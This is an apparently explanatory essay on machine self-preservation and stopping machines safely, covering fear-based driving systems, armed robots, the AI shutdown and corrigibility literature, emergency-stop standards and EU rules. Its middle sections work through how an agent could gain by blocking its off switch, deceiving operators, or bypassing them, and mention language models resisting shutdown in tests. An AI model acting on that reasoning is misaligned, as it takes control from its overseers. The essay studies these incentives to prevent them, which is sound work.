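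Brain-SAD, the system that Rong and colleagues built, computes fear with the same weighted sum, averaged over several imagined steps into the future. When fear is low, a policy for ordinary driving is in charge. When it is high, a faster emergency policy takes over and checks how hard the car must brake for each nearby vehicle:

required braking = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × (distance − minimum gap))

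If the car is closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 25 metres ahead and must keep a gap of 5 metres, it has to brake at 2.5 m/s².

Brain-SAD crossed the hardest of three simulated junctions without a collision in 97.11% of episodes, compared with 93.48% for fear-neuro-inspired learning and 96.67% for SafeAuto, the best of the other rivals, which uses a language model that also takes in images. Each method was tested in three rounds of 150 episodes, so Brain-SAD's lead over SafeAuto amounts to about two episodes, too few to tell the two methods apart. Rong and colleagues also concede that their car was "somewhat aggressive on speeding". It finished fastest, and typically had less time before a possible collision than most of its rivals. A fear signal evidently does not have to make a car drive timidly, because the designers also choose how much to reward speed.

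### Robots with something to lose

None of these cars gives its own survival special importance. *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) does describe a machine that protects itself, a simulated delivery rover that flees from a hostile drone. The rover computes a risk score from four equally weighted inputs: changes in the drone's distance, sound and speed, and the state of the rover's battery. As the score rises, the rover first flees towards its destination at double speed, then zigzags, and finally heads for a refuge.

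Against a drone that never stopped chasing, a rover with no self-preservation reached its destination in 138 of 150 runs. A rover that could only flee did so equally often, though it usually ended up further from the drone. A rover with the full set of behaviours reached its destination only 116 times, and the drone caught it 32 times, compared with 11 for the rover with no self-preservation. The refuge sometimes lay in the drone's direction. At other times the risk score rose and fell, and the rover kept switching between heading for the refuge and heading for the destination while the drone closed in. Against a drone that eventually turned back to save its battery, all three versions succeeded at least 143 times.

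The results do not rule out a better design, and Chiu and colleagues call for more work on how to combine the behaviours. They also chose behaviours that would not hurt the attacker. But the score has no input for people nearby, so a pedestrian in the rover's path would not affect whether it doubles its speed.

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors. The robots would also have internal quantities to keep in balance, as a living body does through homeostasis, the process that keeps temperature, energy and other quantities within the range it needs to survive. Engineers usually try to make robots tougher, but Man and Damasio wanted to make them vulnerable, so that events around a robot would be good or bad for the robot itself. They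 did not claim that such a machine would certainly have feelings, and thought it might behave better even if it only acted as though it had them.

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had earlier shown how to build a body's needs into reinforcement learning. The reward for an action is how much closer it brings the body to its ideal state. If a robot's battery is at 60% and its ideal is 80%, it is 20 points away. Charging to 75% leaves it 5 points away, so the reward is 15. A blow that moves the body 30 points further from its ideal gives a reward of −30.

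In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, applied the idea to ethics in *Preventing antisocial robots*. They argued that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise and imitate emotions without giving them any. They compared the likely result to a sociopath, who understands that other people suffer but is not moved by it. They thought a machine that could itself be harmed would have a basis for empathy when others are harmed. The paper proposes a research programme and does not show that vulnerability has made any robot more empathetic.

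### A risk cost or a wish to survive

The fear signals in the driving studies and the vulnerable body that Man and Damasio describe can both make a machine cautious. But they lead to different behaviour when avoiding harm to someone else means damaging the machine.

Suppose an empty car can either carry on, with a 20% chance of hitting a pedestrian, or swerve into a wall, which will certainly damage the car but hurt nobody. Its designers could give injuring the pedestrian a harm score of 100 and damaging the car a score of 1. Ignoring the small dent from hitting the pedestrian, carrying on then has an expected score of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Swerving has a score of 1, so the car swerves. Now suppose the designers score only damage to the car, with 30 for hitting the wall and 2 for hitting the pedestrian. Carrying on has an expected score of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and swerving has a score of 30, so the car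 carries on.

A fear signal is a penalty on predicted harm, calculated in the same way whether the harm would fall on the machine or on someone else, and it works without any wish to survive. Designers can therefore get it wrong. In SAGE's traffic tests, the predicted harm is a collision or leaving the road, so a 30% chance of hitting a person produces the same fear signal as a 30% chance of hitting a barrier. A car on public roads would need to weigh the consequence as well as the probability, as the driver model of Kolekar and colleagues does.

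A penalty for predicted risk also applies only while the car predicts a risk, so it has no effect when the car is safely parked. A wish to survive would still apply then, and could lead the car to resist being switched off.

Defenders of vulnerable machines reasonably reply that designers can penalise only the harms they think of, while a machine with a body to look after receives a signal from anything that threatens it, foreseen or not. There is some evidence that vulnerability also helps with learning. In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven built an image classifier in which the objects the network recognised could alter its learning rate, so that mistakes could impair the network itself. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the meanings of the categories changed, and the advantage was greatest when they changed fastest.

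Recognising pictures of clothes is very different from driving, though, and a driverless car can respond to unfamiliar situations without a fragile body. SAGE includes its σ and surprise terms for this purpose, although they have gaps. A fragile body would also register little of the harm to a pedestrian.

Christov-Moore and colleagues would answer that empathy closes this gap, because the machine would come to register other people's injuries much as it registers its own. A vulnerable body is not enough to produce that response, since everyone has one and some people are cruel. Engineers would also have to make another person's injury change the machine's internal state. If they can build this link reliably, it already acts as a penalty for harming others, and it is hard to see what the fragile body adds. If they can't, the machine will look after only itself.

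A more modest case for machines that look after themselves is that a car with worn brakes endangers everybody. The car should monitor its own condition and go for repair before something fails. A maintenance limit on brake wear is enough for that, and it does not make the car spare its brakes when a child runs into the road.

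## Why a wish to survive can make a machine more dangerous

A machine can maintain its brakes without wanting to survive, and adding that wish can do harm. A robot that values its own body may, in protecting itself, hurt people it has failed to identify. A robot that wants to keep running has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, though a machine that values only its task can also resist shutdown.

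### Armed robots that can wait

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Arkin argues against giving armed robots a drive to preserve themselves. Soldiers often have to decide whether to fire at someone they cannot identify. Waiting may get them killed, so a frightened soldier may shoot first and hit a civilian. A robot with no drive to preserve itself is not under this pressure, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target.

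A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a figure approaching in the dark is an attacker with probability p and otherwise a civilian. Firing kills a civilian with probability 1 − p. If the figure is an attacker, waiting gets the soldier killed half the time. A soldier who counts their own life w times as heavily as a civilian's will fire when

0.5 × p × w > 1 − p

With w = 1, the soldier fires once p exceeds 0.67. With w = 5, the soldier fires once p exceeds 0.29, when the person is still more likely to be a civilian. If losing a robot counts for a hundredth of a civilian's life, w is 0.01 and the robot fires only once p exceeds 0.995.

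Arkin supports his low opinion of human conduct in battle with a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, which included damaging property unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to do so. This supports his claim that robots would not act out of anger better than it supports his claim about self-protection. He lists no findings on how often soldiers shot civilians because they feared for their own lives.

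A robot also waits only if its own estimate is uncertain. If it labels a farmer carrying a spade as an attacker with probability 0.999, it fires even at the strict threshold of 0.995. Arkin accepts that telling combatants from civilians is an unsolved problem. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he adds that it is also difficult to recognise people who are out of the fight, such as the wounded. Arkin (2015) would limit such weapons to narrow missions, such as guarding a perimeter, with soldiers present and able to override them. He opposed an immediate ban but favoured a moratorium until researchers know whether the robots would save civilians.

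Commanders may also value the robot. If robots are scarce and a commander considers losing one half as bad as a civilian death, w is 0.5 and the threshold falls to 0.8. It falls further if the robot is guarding a squad, because waiting then puts soldiers' lives at risk. A robot with no drive to preserve itself can therefore be made to wait, but only if commanders choose that.

### Protecting the car and protecting its passengers

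An empty car, like the armed robot, can take damage to spare a person, for example by swerving into a wall to miss a pedestrian. It can also brake hard for a shape that could be a child or a bag.

If the car is carrying a passenger, hitting the wall may injure or kill them. But protecting the passenger can conflict with protecting the car. A crumple zone protects the people inside by letting the front of the car collapse. A car that tried to preserve its bodywork might choose a collision that was worse for them.

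Whether a car should sacrifice its passenger is a harder question. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked people in the United States about it in six online surveys, reported in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it was more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

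Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people, but were less willing to buy one. On a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car was 50 if it always protected its passengers, and 19 if it would sacrifice them and a family member to save more people. They were also less likely to buy a car if government rules required such sacrifices, with a median of 21, compared with 59 without the rules. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that requiring sacrifice might cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of cars that crash less often.

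These participants were paid to answer online questions about cars few of them could have ridden in, and the scenarios made it certain who would die. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) warns against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues had people steer through similar dilemmas in a virtual driving experiment, including some that involved sacrificing themselves. The participants generally spared the largest number of people, but they were in no danger, so their choices are weak evidence of what a frightened driver would do.

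The disagreement is about how much weight to give a passenger's life. Designers can assign a penalty to injuring a passenger, as they do to injuring a pedestrian, and argue about the size of each. Giving the car a separate wish to protect itself does not help them set those penalties.

### Ranking survival last

The three laws in Isaac Asimov's science fiction are a well-known way to keep a robot's self-protection under control. The first forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

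This ranking gives the right answer for the empty car, because it puts the pedestrian's safety before the car's. But a strict ranking lets any risk to a person, however small, outweigh every order. All driving carries some risk, so a car that took the first law literally could hardly drive at all. It would also have to recognise people reliably. If it labelled a cyclist as a shadow, it would not apply the first law, and under the third it would still swerve towards the cyclist to avoid a pothole.

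In 2009 two engineers, Robin Murphy and David Woods, proposed replacement laws, which Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) presented as safer and more realistic. Their first law allows people to deploy a robot only if the robot and its operators together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles, so it might obey its operator and ignore a hacker.

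Their third law permits self-protection only where it allows a smooth transfer of control to others. They kept some self-protection because a distant operator may be tired or may see the danger too late. They compared a robot that must wait for permission to an astronaut asking mission control whether to duck. Under this law, a car whose brakes are fading may slow down to save itself, but it may not lock out its remote operator or abruptly hand over control halfway round a bend.

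*Bridging the Ethical Gap* (IEEE Intelligent Systems, 2016) objects that Asimov's laws and Murphy and Woods's laws both assume a robot can make moral decisions. This is a fair criticism of Asimov's laws but a weaker one of Murphy and Woods's, whose first law puts the duty on the people who deploy the machine.

Asimov's laws rank obedience above survival, so a robot should switch off when told to. But the first law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm, ranks above both. A robot that predicted that someone would come to harm without its help would therefore have a reason to refuse the order, even if its designers had deleted the third law, which tells it to protect itself.

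### A goal can be reason enough to stay on

The same reasoning applies to much less noble goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced goal-seeking systems would develop "drives", including one toward self-protection. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the point about a robot sent on an errand: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

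Suppose a delivery robot's only goal is to maximise deliveries. It has ten parcels left, and there is a 30% chance that its operator will switch it off before it delivers any. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected total is 0.7 × 10 = 7 parcels. If it can block the switch without reducing its deliveries, the expected total rises to 10. It therefore has a reason to block the switch, although it has no fear and its goal does not include survival.

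Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this kind of argument needs more premises than its defenders usually state. A machine may have several goals, and one may be to respect what people want. Staying on may help with one goal without helping with all of them together, depending on how the machine weighs them. If the delivery robot counts disobeying its operator as worse than losing three parcels, it leaves the switch alone. Thorstad mainly targets the claim that advanced AI would resist shutdown even when its actions were leading to an existential catastrophe, but the objection applies equally to the delivery robot.

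A wish to survive can still make a machine more dangerous. Designers who add one give the machine a goal that always favours staying on. They also make it harder for the machine to tell friends from enemies, because a robot that flees threats, like the simulated rover chased by a drone, would have to distinguish an attack from an operator's attempt to override it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. In the game, a robot aims to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

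Suppose a remote operator has a better view than the driverless car at the junction with dead traffic lights. Crossing is worth +10 if the gap in the traffic is as large as the car estimates, which has a probability of 0.8, and −20 if the car has misjudged the gap. Switching off is worth 0.

| The car's choice | Gap is large enough (0.8) | Gap is too small (0.2) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
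| Cross at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an informed operator | +10 | 0 | 8 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than crossing at once, because the operator removes a 0.2 chance of losing 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always decides correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, because the person's use of the switch then gives the robot information.

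People make mistakes, however. Suppose the operator is wrong at rate e, stopping good crossings and allowing bad ones equally often. Deferring is now worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

Deferring yields more than 4 only while the operator's error rate, e, is below 1/3. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the operator is wrong 10% of the time, when deferring yields 6.8, but not if the operator is wrong 40% of the time, when it yields 3.2.

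Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They describe a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Their example shows that a machine should not always defer to whoever can reach the button.

The car's confidence also affects whether it defers. If it estimates the chance of a safe gap at 0.99, crossing at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it defers only to an operator who is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If the 0.99 is a mistake, the car bypasses an operator who could have prevented a crash. Designers cannot fix this by making the car as uncertain as possible, because a car that knows too little about what people want will be safe but not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of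 usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

Now give the car a wish to survive, in the form of a bonus s for staying on. With an operator who never errs, the expected values are:

- crossing at once: 4 + s
- deferring: 0.8 × (10 + s) = 8 + 0.8s

The car scores higher by bypassing the operator and crossing at once when s, the bonus for staying on, is more than 20. This threshold equals the harm from a crash in the bad case. A smaller bonus is enough when the operator is fallible. If the operator errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 6.8 + 0.74s, and the car bypasses the operator once s exceeds about 10.8.

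*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the problem in the standard form for games in which one player lacks information about the payoffs. The result still assumes that the robot's goals already match the person's, which nobody knows how to guarantee, and that the operator's answer is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. On the road, waiting for an answer also makes the outcome worse. If the delay takes away more than 2.8 points, it is no longer worth asking even the operator who is wrong only 10% of the time.

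### Learning from interruptions

Unlike the car in the off-switch game, which works out what the switch means, a robot that learns by trial and error might come to avoid interruptions simply because they reduce its reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that can sort boxes in a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Its designers want it to go outside, but half the time it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Another robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

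A safely interruptible robot learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. Orseau and Armstrong achieve this by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, in which a button forces it to choose "stop". They limit how often the button takes effect early in training so the robot can still try everything.

Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Sarsa, a standard learning method, values an action partly by what the robot actually does next. If the robot carries a box half the time and stops the other half, Sarsa values going outside at about 0.5. Q-learning, another standard method, uses the best thing the robot could have done next, so it values going outside at about 1 and the robot keeps going outside. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and that a simple change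 makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

The drawback is that the robot learns nothing from the interruption. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have already chosen the right reward, so there is nothing to correct. But a driver who brakes because the car is pulling out in front of a cyclist would want the car to learn from that. For this reason SAGE, the driving system with a fear signal, trains on what its fallback controller did after each handover. Designers who want a robot to learn from corrections but not from other interruptions have to separate stops made because the robot was wrong from stops made because of rain, for example, and the button press alone doesn't distinguish them.

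### Building a machine that accepts correction

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked for more than a machine that leaves its switch alone. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, including by changing its goals. For a machine with a shutdown button, they set five requirements:

1. It shuts down when someone presses the button.
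2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other machines only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

An obvious approach is to reward shutting down, but the second and third requirements make it hard to choose the reward. Take a machine that expects 10 from its normal work, and whose operators will press the button with probability 0.5. For an effort that costs 1 if it carries on working, it can cut that probability to 0.1 by deceiving them, or raise it to 0.9 by alarming them. With a reward of c for shutting down, the three courses are worth:

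- leaving the operators alone: 5 + 0.5c
- preventing the press: 8.1 + 0.1c
- provoking the press: 0.9 + 0.9c

If c is below 7.75, the machine prefers to prevent the button press. If c is above 10.25, it prefers to provoke one, perhaps by doing something harmful. Setting c at 10, the value of carrying on, removes both incentives, an approach researchers call utility indifference. But an indifferent machine also has no reason to maintain the button, so it might let the wiring corrode.

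Soares and colleagues were equally doubtful about penalties for deceiving operators or blocking the button. A capable machine that still wanted to avoid shutdown would look for ways to do so that the penalty's wording did not cover. They compared adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. They did not think uncertainty about goals was enough either, because a machine told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drug to give everyone and still resist attempts to stop it. This counts against Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' solution only if the designers have made the machine uncertain about the wrong thing, which is easy to do.

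Later papers differ on how much is achievable. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five requirements in every situation of a certain class. In that class the machine can, among other things, set its own reward to a constant more than twice as large as any reward it could normally get. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a method for converting any goal into one that accepts updates, and claims to meet every requirement except the fourth, for which it proposes an extension. The two results need not conflict, because the transformation changes the goal, while the proof concerns one fixed reward over a whole class of problems.

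Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose machines whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a machine would do useful work because its operators would shut it down in return. It would also act as a tripwire, because finding an unexpected way to switch itself off would reveal a dangerous ability. The worry is that the machine would do harm to get itself shut down, although Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can prevent this.

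Elliott Thornley proposed another approach, which is to train machines to do as well as possible within any given running time but to have no preference between a short run and a long one. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2026 in small grid worlds where the machine collected coins, and the training worked almost perfectly. Thorstad objects to how much performance the approach sacrifices. If a short run earns 1 coin and a long run earns 100, a machine that chooses evenly between them averages 50.5, while an ordinary one takes the long run and earns 100. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the ordinary machine is to resist shutdown when it matters.

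Thorstad also thinks much of this work overlooks the information in a shutdown request. An urgent request to stop is evidence that something is wrong, and a machine that cares about the outcome should take that into account. The off-switch game relies on the same reasoning, which fails when the machine doesn't care what people want or is too sure that it already knows.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) defines the shutdown problem as the problem of building useful agents that do not resist shutdown. The problem is no longer purely theoretical, because some language models have acted against shutdown in tests, although Thorstad considers the evidence too narrow to support broad conclusions. It arises only for machines that can find ways to interfere with their own shutdown. Soares and colleagues point out that it is straightforward to program a simple machine to stop at the press of a button. A driverless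 car whose planner only compares paths and speeds cannot plan around a physical stop button unless its designers give it the means and a reason to.

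## Safe states and emergency stops

A machine that doesn't resist its stop button still has to be safe after someone presses it. It should end up in what engineers call a safe state, a condition that has an acceptably low risk of harm and that the machine can hold without further action. A drone hovering over an empty field is not in a safe state, even though it endangers nobody, because its motors have to keep running and its battery will eventually go flat.

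The safe state depends on the machine. For a factory robot arm, it is usually standing still with the motors off. The *Safety Functions Table* from Universal Robots, a Danish maker of such arms, defines the safe state after a fault as a stop with drive power removed. An airliner at 10,000 metres must fly to a runway before it can reach a safe state. A stopped car may be safe in a car park but unsafe in a motorway lane.

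Whether a stopped machine is safe also depends on when it stopped. A robot arm with its brakes locked is harmless to a worker standing beside it, but if it stopped while pressing the worker's hand against a table, the brakes will keep the hand trapped. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the 2025 robot standards distinguish contact that clamps part of the body from contact that only pushes it away. Someone has to be able to move the arm off a trapped hand while the motors are unpowered, and CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025), the European edition of the main robot standard, has a clause on movement without drive power.

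### Fail-safe, fail-operational and degraded operation

A fail-safe machine goes to a safe state after a fault. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, if someone cuts a wire in the emergency-stop circuit of one of the company's arms, the arm detects the fault and immediately cuts its own power. Otherwise, the arm would keep working with a broken stop button, and people might not notice until they needed it. However, a loose wire can also halt production.

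A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault for long enough to reach a safe state. Airliners that land automatically in thick fog need this, because the pilots may not see enough of the runway to take over in the last seconds. If one part of a fail-operational landing system breaks at that point, the remaining parts complete the landing.

In degraded operation, the machine keeps running with reduced abilities. Mark Mueller and Raffaello D'Andrea showed in 2014 that a drone with four propellers can lose one and stay under control. It spins continuously and can't control its heading, but the other three propellers still keep it in the air and control where it flies. The drone can no longer do much useful work, but it can land, so it is also fail-operational.

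### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the motors' power. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* lists the same three categories from the equivalent US standard.

| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards | Use in a Universal Robots arm |
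|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | Off | A fault in the safety system |
| 1 | The motors brake under power, then power goes off | Off | Someone presses the emergency stop |
| 2 | The motors brake under power | On | A scanner detects a person approaching |

A category 0 stop acts at once, but each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* warns. An arm reaching through the window of a car body could then hit the frame. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but requires a working controller, so category 0 is the better choice when the controller itself may be at fault.

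After a category 2 stop, the motors hold the arm still so that work can resume quickly, and a separate function checks that the arm does not move. Strictly speaking, the arm is not in a safe state, because it relies on the motors to stay in place and the maker's definition of a safe state includes only categories 0 and 1. The arrangement is acceptable because the monitoring function can cut the power if the arm starts to drift.

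### The emergency stop

The first edition of ISO 13850, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for emergency stops, required the stop to override all other functions in every operating mode, without interfering with equipment for freeing trapped people (ISO, 1996). The current edition, from 2015, keeps this rule. A single human action must be enough to start the stop, which must be category 0 or 1. The stop command stays in force until someone resets the device by hand. Resetting it must allow a restart but not cause one.

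Designers may not use an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and sensors, because it works only if somebody notices the danger and reaches the button. If that takes 1.5 seconds, an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.5 metres before it begins to stop. The ISO standard also exempts hand-held machines and machines for which "an emergency stop would not reduce the risk".

### Which stop suits a factory robot

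The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, requires three stops with different purposes. One is the emergency stop, which a person triggers when they see something going wrong. A category 1 stop is usually right if the arm is reaching into a tight space or carrying a load that a sudden jolt could throw. A category 0 stop is better if braking under power would take too long or might not work.

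A protective stop is automatic, for example when someone walks through a light curtain. Category 2 suits an arm that workers approach dozens of times a shift, while category 0 or 1 is better if they will be reaching into the machine and a sudden movement could injure them. Whatever the category, the sensor has to detect people early enough. Designers commonly assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so if the sensor and arm together take 0.5 seconds to stop the motion, a person covers 0.8 metres in that time. The sensor must therefore detect them at least that far from the danger, with an additional allowance for an outstretched arm. (Universal Robots calls this a "safeguard stop" and uses "protective stop" for stops unrelated to safety, as Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ* explains, so anyone comparing its manuals with the standard has to be careful.)

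A normal stop is for routine use, such as at the end of a shift. The robot should not drop what it is holding, so a category 1 stop is a sensible choice, with brakes and a gripper that hold without power. Category 2 is enough for a short pause. IBF Solutions adds that workers who have a normal stop should be less likely to misuse the emergency stop for routine stops.

The standard allows the emergency stop to be less reliable than the protective stop. It grades safety functions by performance level, from PL a, the least reliable, to PL e. The default is PL c for an emergency stop and PL d for a protective stop, whereas the previous edition required PL d for both. At the highest failure rate each level allows, a PL d function fails dangerously once in a million hours of operation, or about 114 years, and a PL c function once in about 38 years. The emergency stop's requirement is probably lower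 because it is a backup that people seldom need, while a protective stop has to work every time someone approaches.

Even low failure rates matter across a large fleet. Universal Robots states that each of its safety functions has fewer than 1.8 dangerous failures per 10 million hours. If 10,000 arms ran continuously, a function with a failure rate just below that limit would fail dangerously about 16 times a year across the fleet.

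Someone programming a robot may have to stand beside it with a handheld controller. KAN's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), which discusses the draft of the new edition, explains that such a controller needs both an emergency stop and a three-stage enabling button. The robot can move only while the person holds the button halfway in. Letting go of the button or squeezing it hard stops the robot, because a frightened person might do either.

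The weakest robots have lighter requirements, since they can barely hurt anyone and their safety depends less on stopping in time. *Updates to ISO 10218-2 & -2:2011* (Nelson Shea, 2022) presented a draft in which this class covered robots that weigh less than 10 kg and, even without software limits, cannot exceed 50 newtons of force or 250 millimetres per second.

### Legged robots

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. If a category 0 stop locks its joints, a robot 1.7 metres tall will topple like a pole, and its head will hit the floor at about

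√(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 metres per second, or 25 km/h.

If the robot's joints go limp instead, it will crumple and probably land closer to its feet. Either way, pressing the emergency stop button can put someone standing next to the robot in more danger.

A category 2 stop keeps the robot standing only while its battery and balance software work. It is better for the robot to sit or squat and then cut the power. This is a category 1 stop that takes a few seconds longer than usual, and the robot has to be fail-operational during those seconds. A robot that has lost balance control cannot sit down, so its designers also have to plan for a fall, for example by keeping people out of range.

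No published ISO standard covers this problem yet. By June 2026 ISO had begun consulting its committee on a draft of ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power". The document was a working draft a year earlier, and it must go through further drafts and votes before publication. The drafters argued in their original proposal to ISO that existing standards leave a gap, because ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply to factories.

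One proposed part would cover the robot itself, and a later one would cover integrating it into a workplace. The first part is to address all significant hazards in normal use and foreseeable misuse, but the committee has not yet decided how a balancing robot must stop. This part excludes robots used in homes and other places open to the public, where a falling robot might land on a child, and robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control.

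### Drones and spacecraft

A drone that loses its radio link can hover, land or fly home. By default, a drone running PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, hovers for five seconds after losing the pilot's control signal to give the link time to recover. If the signal doesn't return, the drone climbs to a set height (60 metres by default), flies straight back to its launch point and lands. Operators can choose a different response, such as landing immediately.

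Flying home is the wrong choice if the drone cannot get there. Suppose it is 2.4 km downwind of its launch point with eight minutes of battery left. Its airspeed is 12 metres per second, but an 8 metre per second headwind cuts its ground speed to 4 metres per second. The flight home would take ten minutes, so the drone would come down nearly 500 metres short, on whatever is below. Landing at once in an empty field would be safer. If the drone is over a crowd, it should first fly somewhere clear. Returning is also a mistake if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved.

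Spacecraft can often wait much longer. In safe mode, a solar-powered spacecraft switches off whatever it does not need, turns its panels to the Sun and waits for instructions. NASA's Juno probe entered safe mode in October 2016, about 13 hours before a close pass of Jupiter. It missed the observations planned for that pass, but engineers later returned it to normal operation.

Safe mode could have ended the Juno mission if it had been triggered while the spacecraft was entering orbit around Jupiter. To enter orbit, Juno had to turn its solar panels away from the Sun and fire its engine for 35 minutes. If it had stopped early to face the Sun and wait for instructions, it might have flown past the planet. Engineers therefore commonly program spacecraft to continue through such manoeuvres despite faults that would normally trigger safe mode.

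### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state, so providers will have to define it for each system.

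The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reported that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and the later one is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Article 14 does not apply directly to road vehicles or civil aircraft, which the Act leaves to separate legislation.

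The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires autonomous mobile machinery to have a supervisory function that remotely gives a supervisor information about the machine and warnings of danger. The supervisor must be able to stop and restart the machine remotely, or move it to a safe position and into a safe state. The function may allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the area where the machine moves and works, directly or through cameras, and the machine's protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

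A lost connection can require a machine to stop when nobody can help it. Its designers should ask whether the machine can reach the proposed safe state after the fault, hold that state without help and leave it safely. For example, a driverless loader that loses its radio link on a quarry slope can stop if its brakes and steering work without the link. Brakes that need hydraulic pressure to hold may slip overnight, so the loader should have spring-applied brakes, which clamp shut when the pressure drops. When the link returns, the loader must stay where it is until the supervisor has checked the area, because a mechanic may be underneath it.

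## Cautious defaults and what they cost

A driverless loader that has stopped on a slope can stay there until somebody checks the area. A driverless car travelling at 50 km/h can't wait for that check when its camera picks up a grey shape that may be a child or a puff of steam. It needs a cautious default for the second or two before the picture becomes clearer, so its engineers have to set how probable a real obstacle must be for the car to brake.

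### Braking for something that may not be there

Suppose a needless stop does harm f, and hitting a real obstacle does harm L. If the obstacle is real with probability p, and braking always prevents the collision, then braking has an expected harm of (1 − p) × f and driving on has an expected harm of p × L. Braking is better when

p > f ÷ (f + L)

*Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (Motro, Ghosh and Bhat, 2017) derives the same threshold for collision alarms in general. With f = 1 and L = 999, the car should brake whenever the probability exceeds 0.1%.

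Most of the car's stops will then be needless. Suppose it meets 10,000 faint shapes, each with a 0.2% chance of being a real obstacle. It brakes for all of them, and about 20 are real. By the car's own numbers this is the right policy, because the 9,980 needless stops do 9,980 units of harm, while hitting the 20 obstacles would have done 19,980. But its passengers sit through about 499 needless stops for every necessary one.

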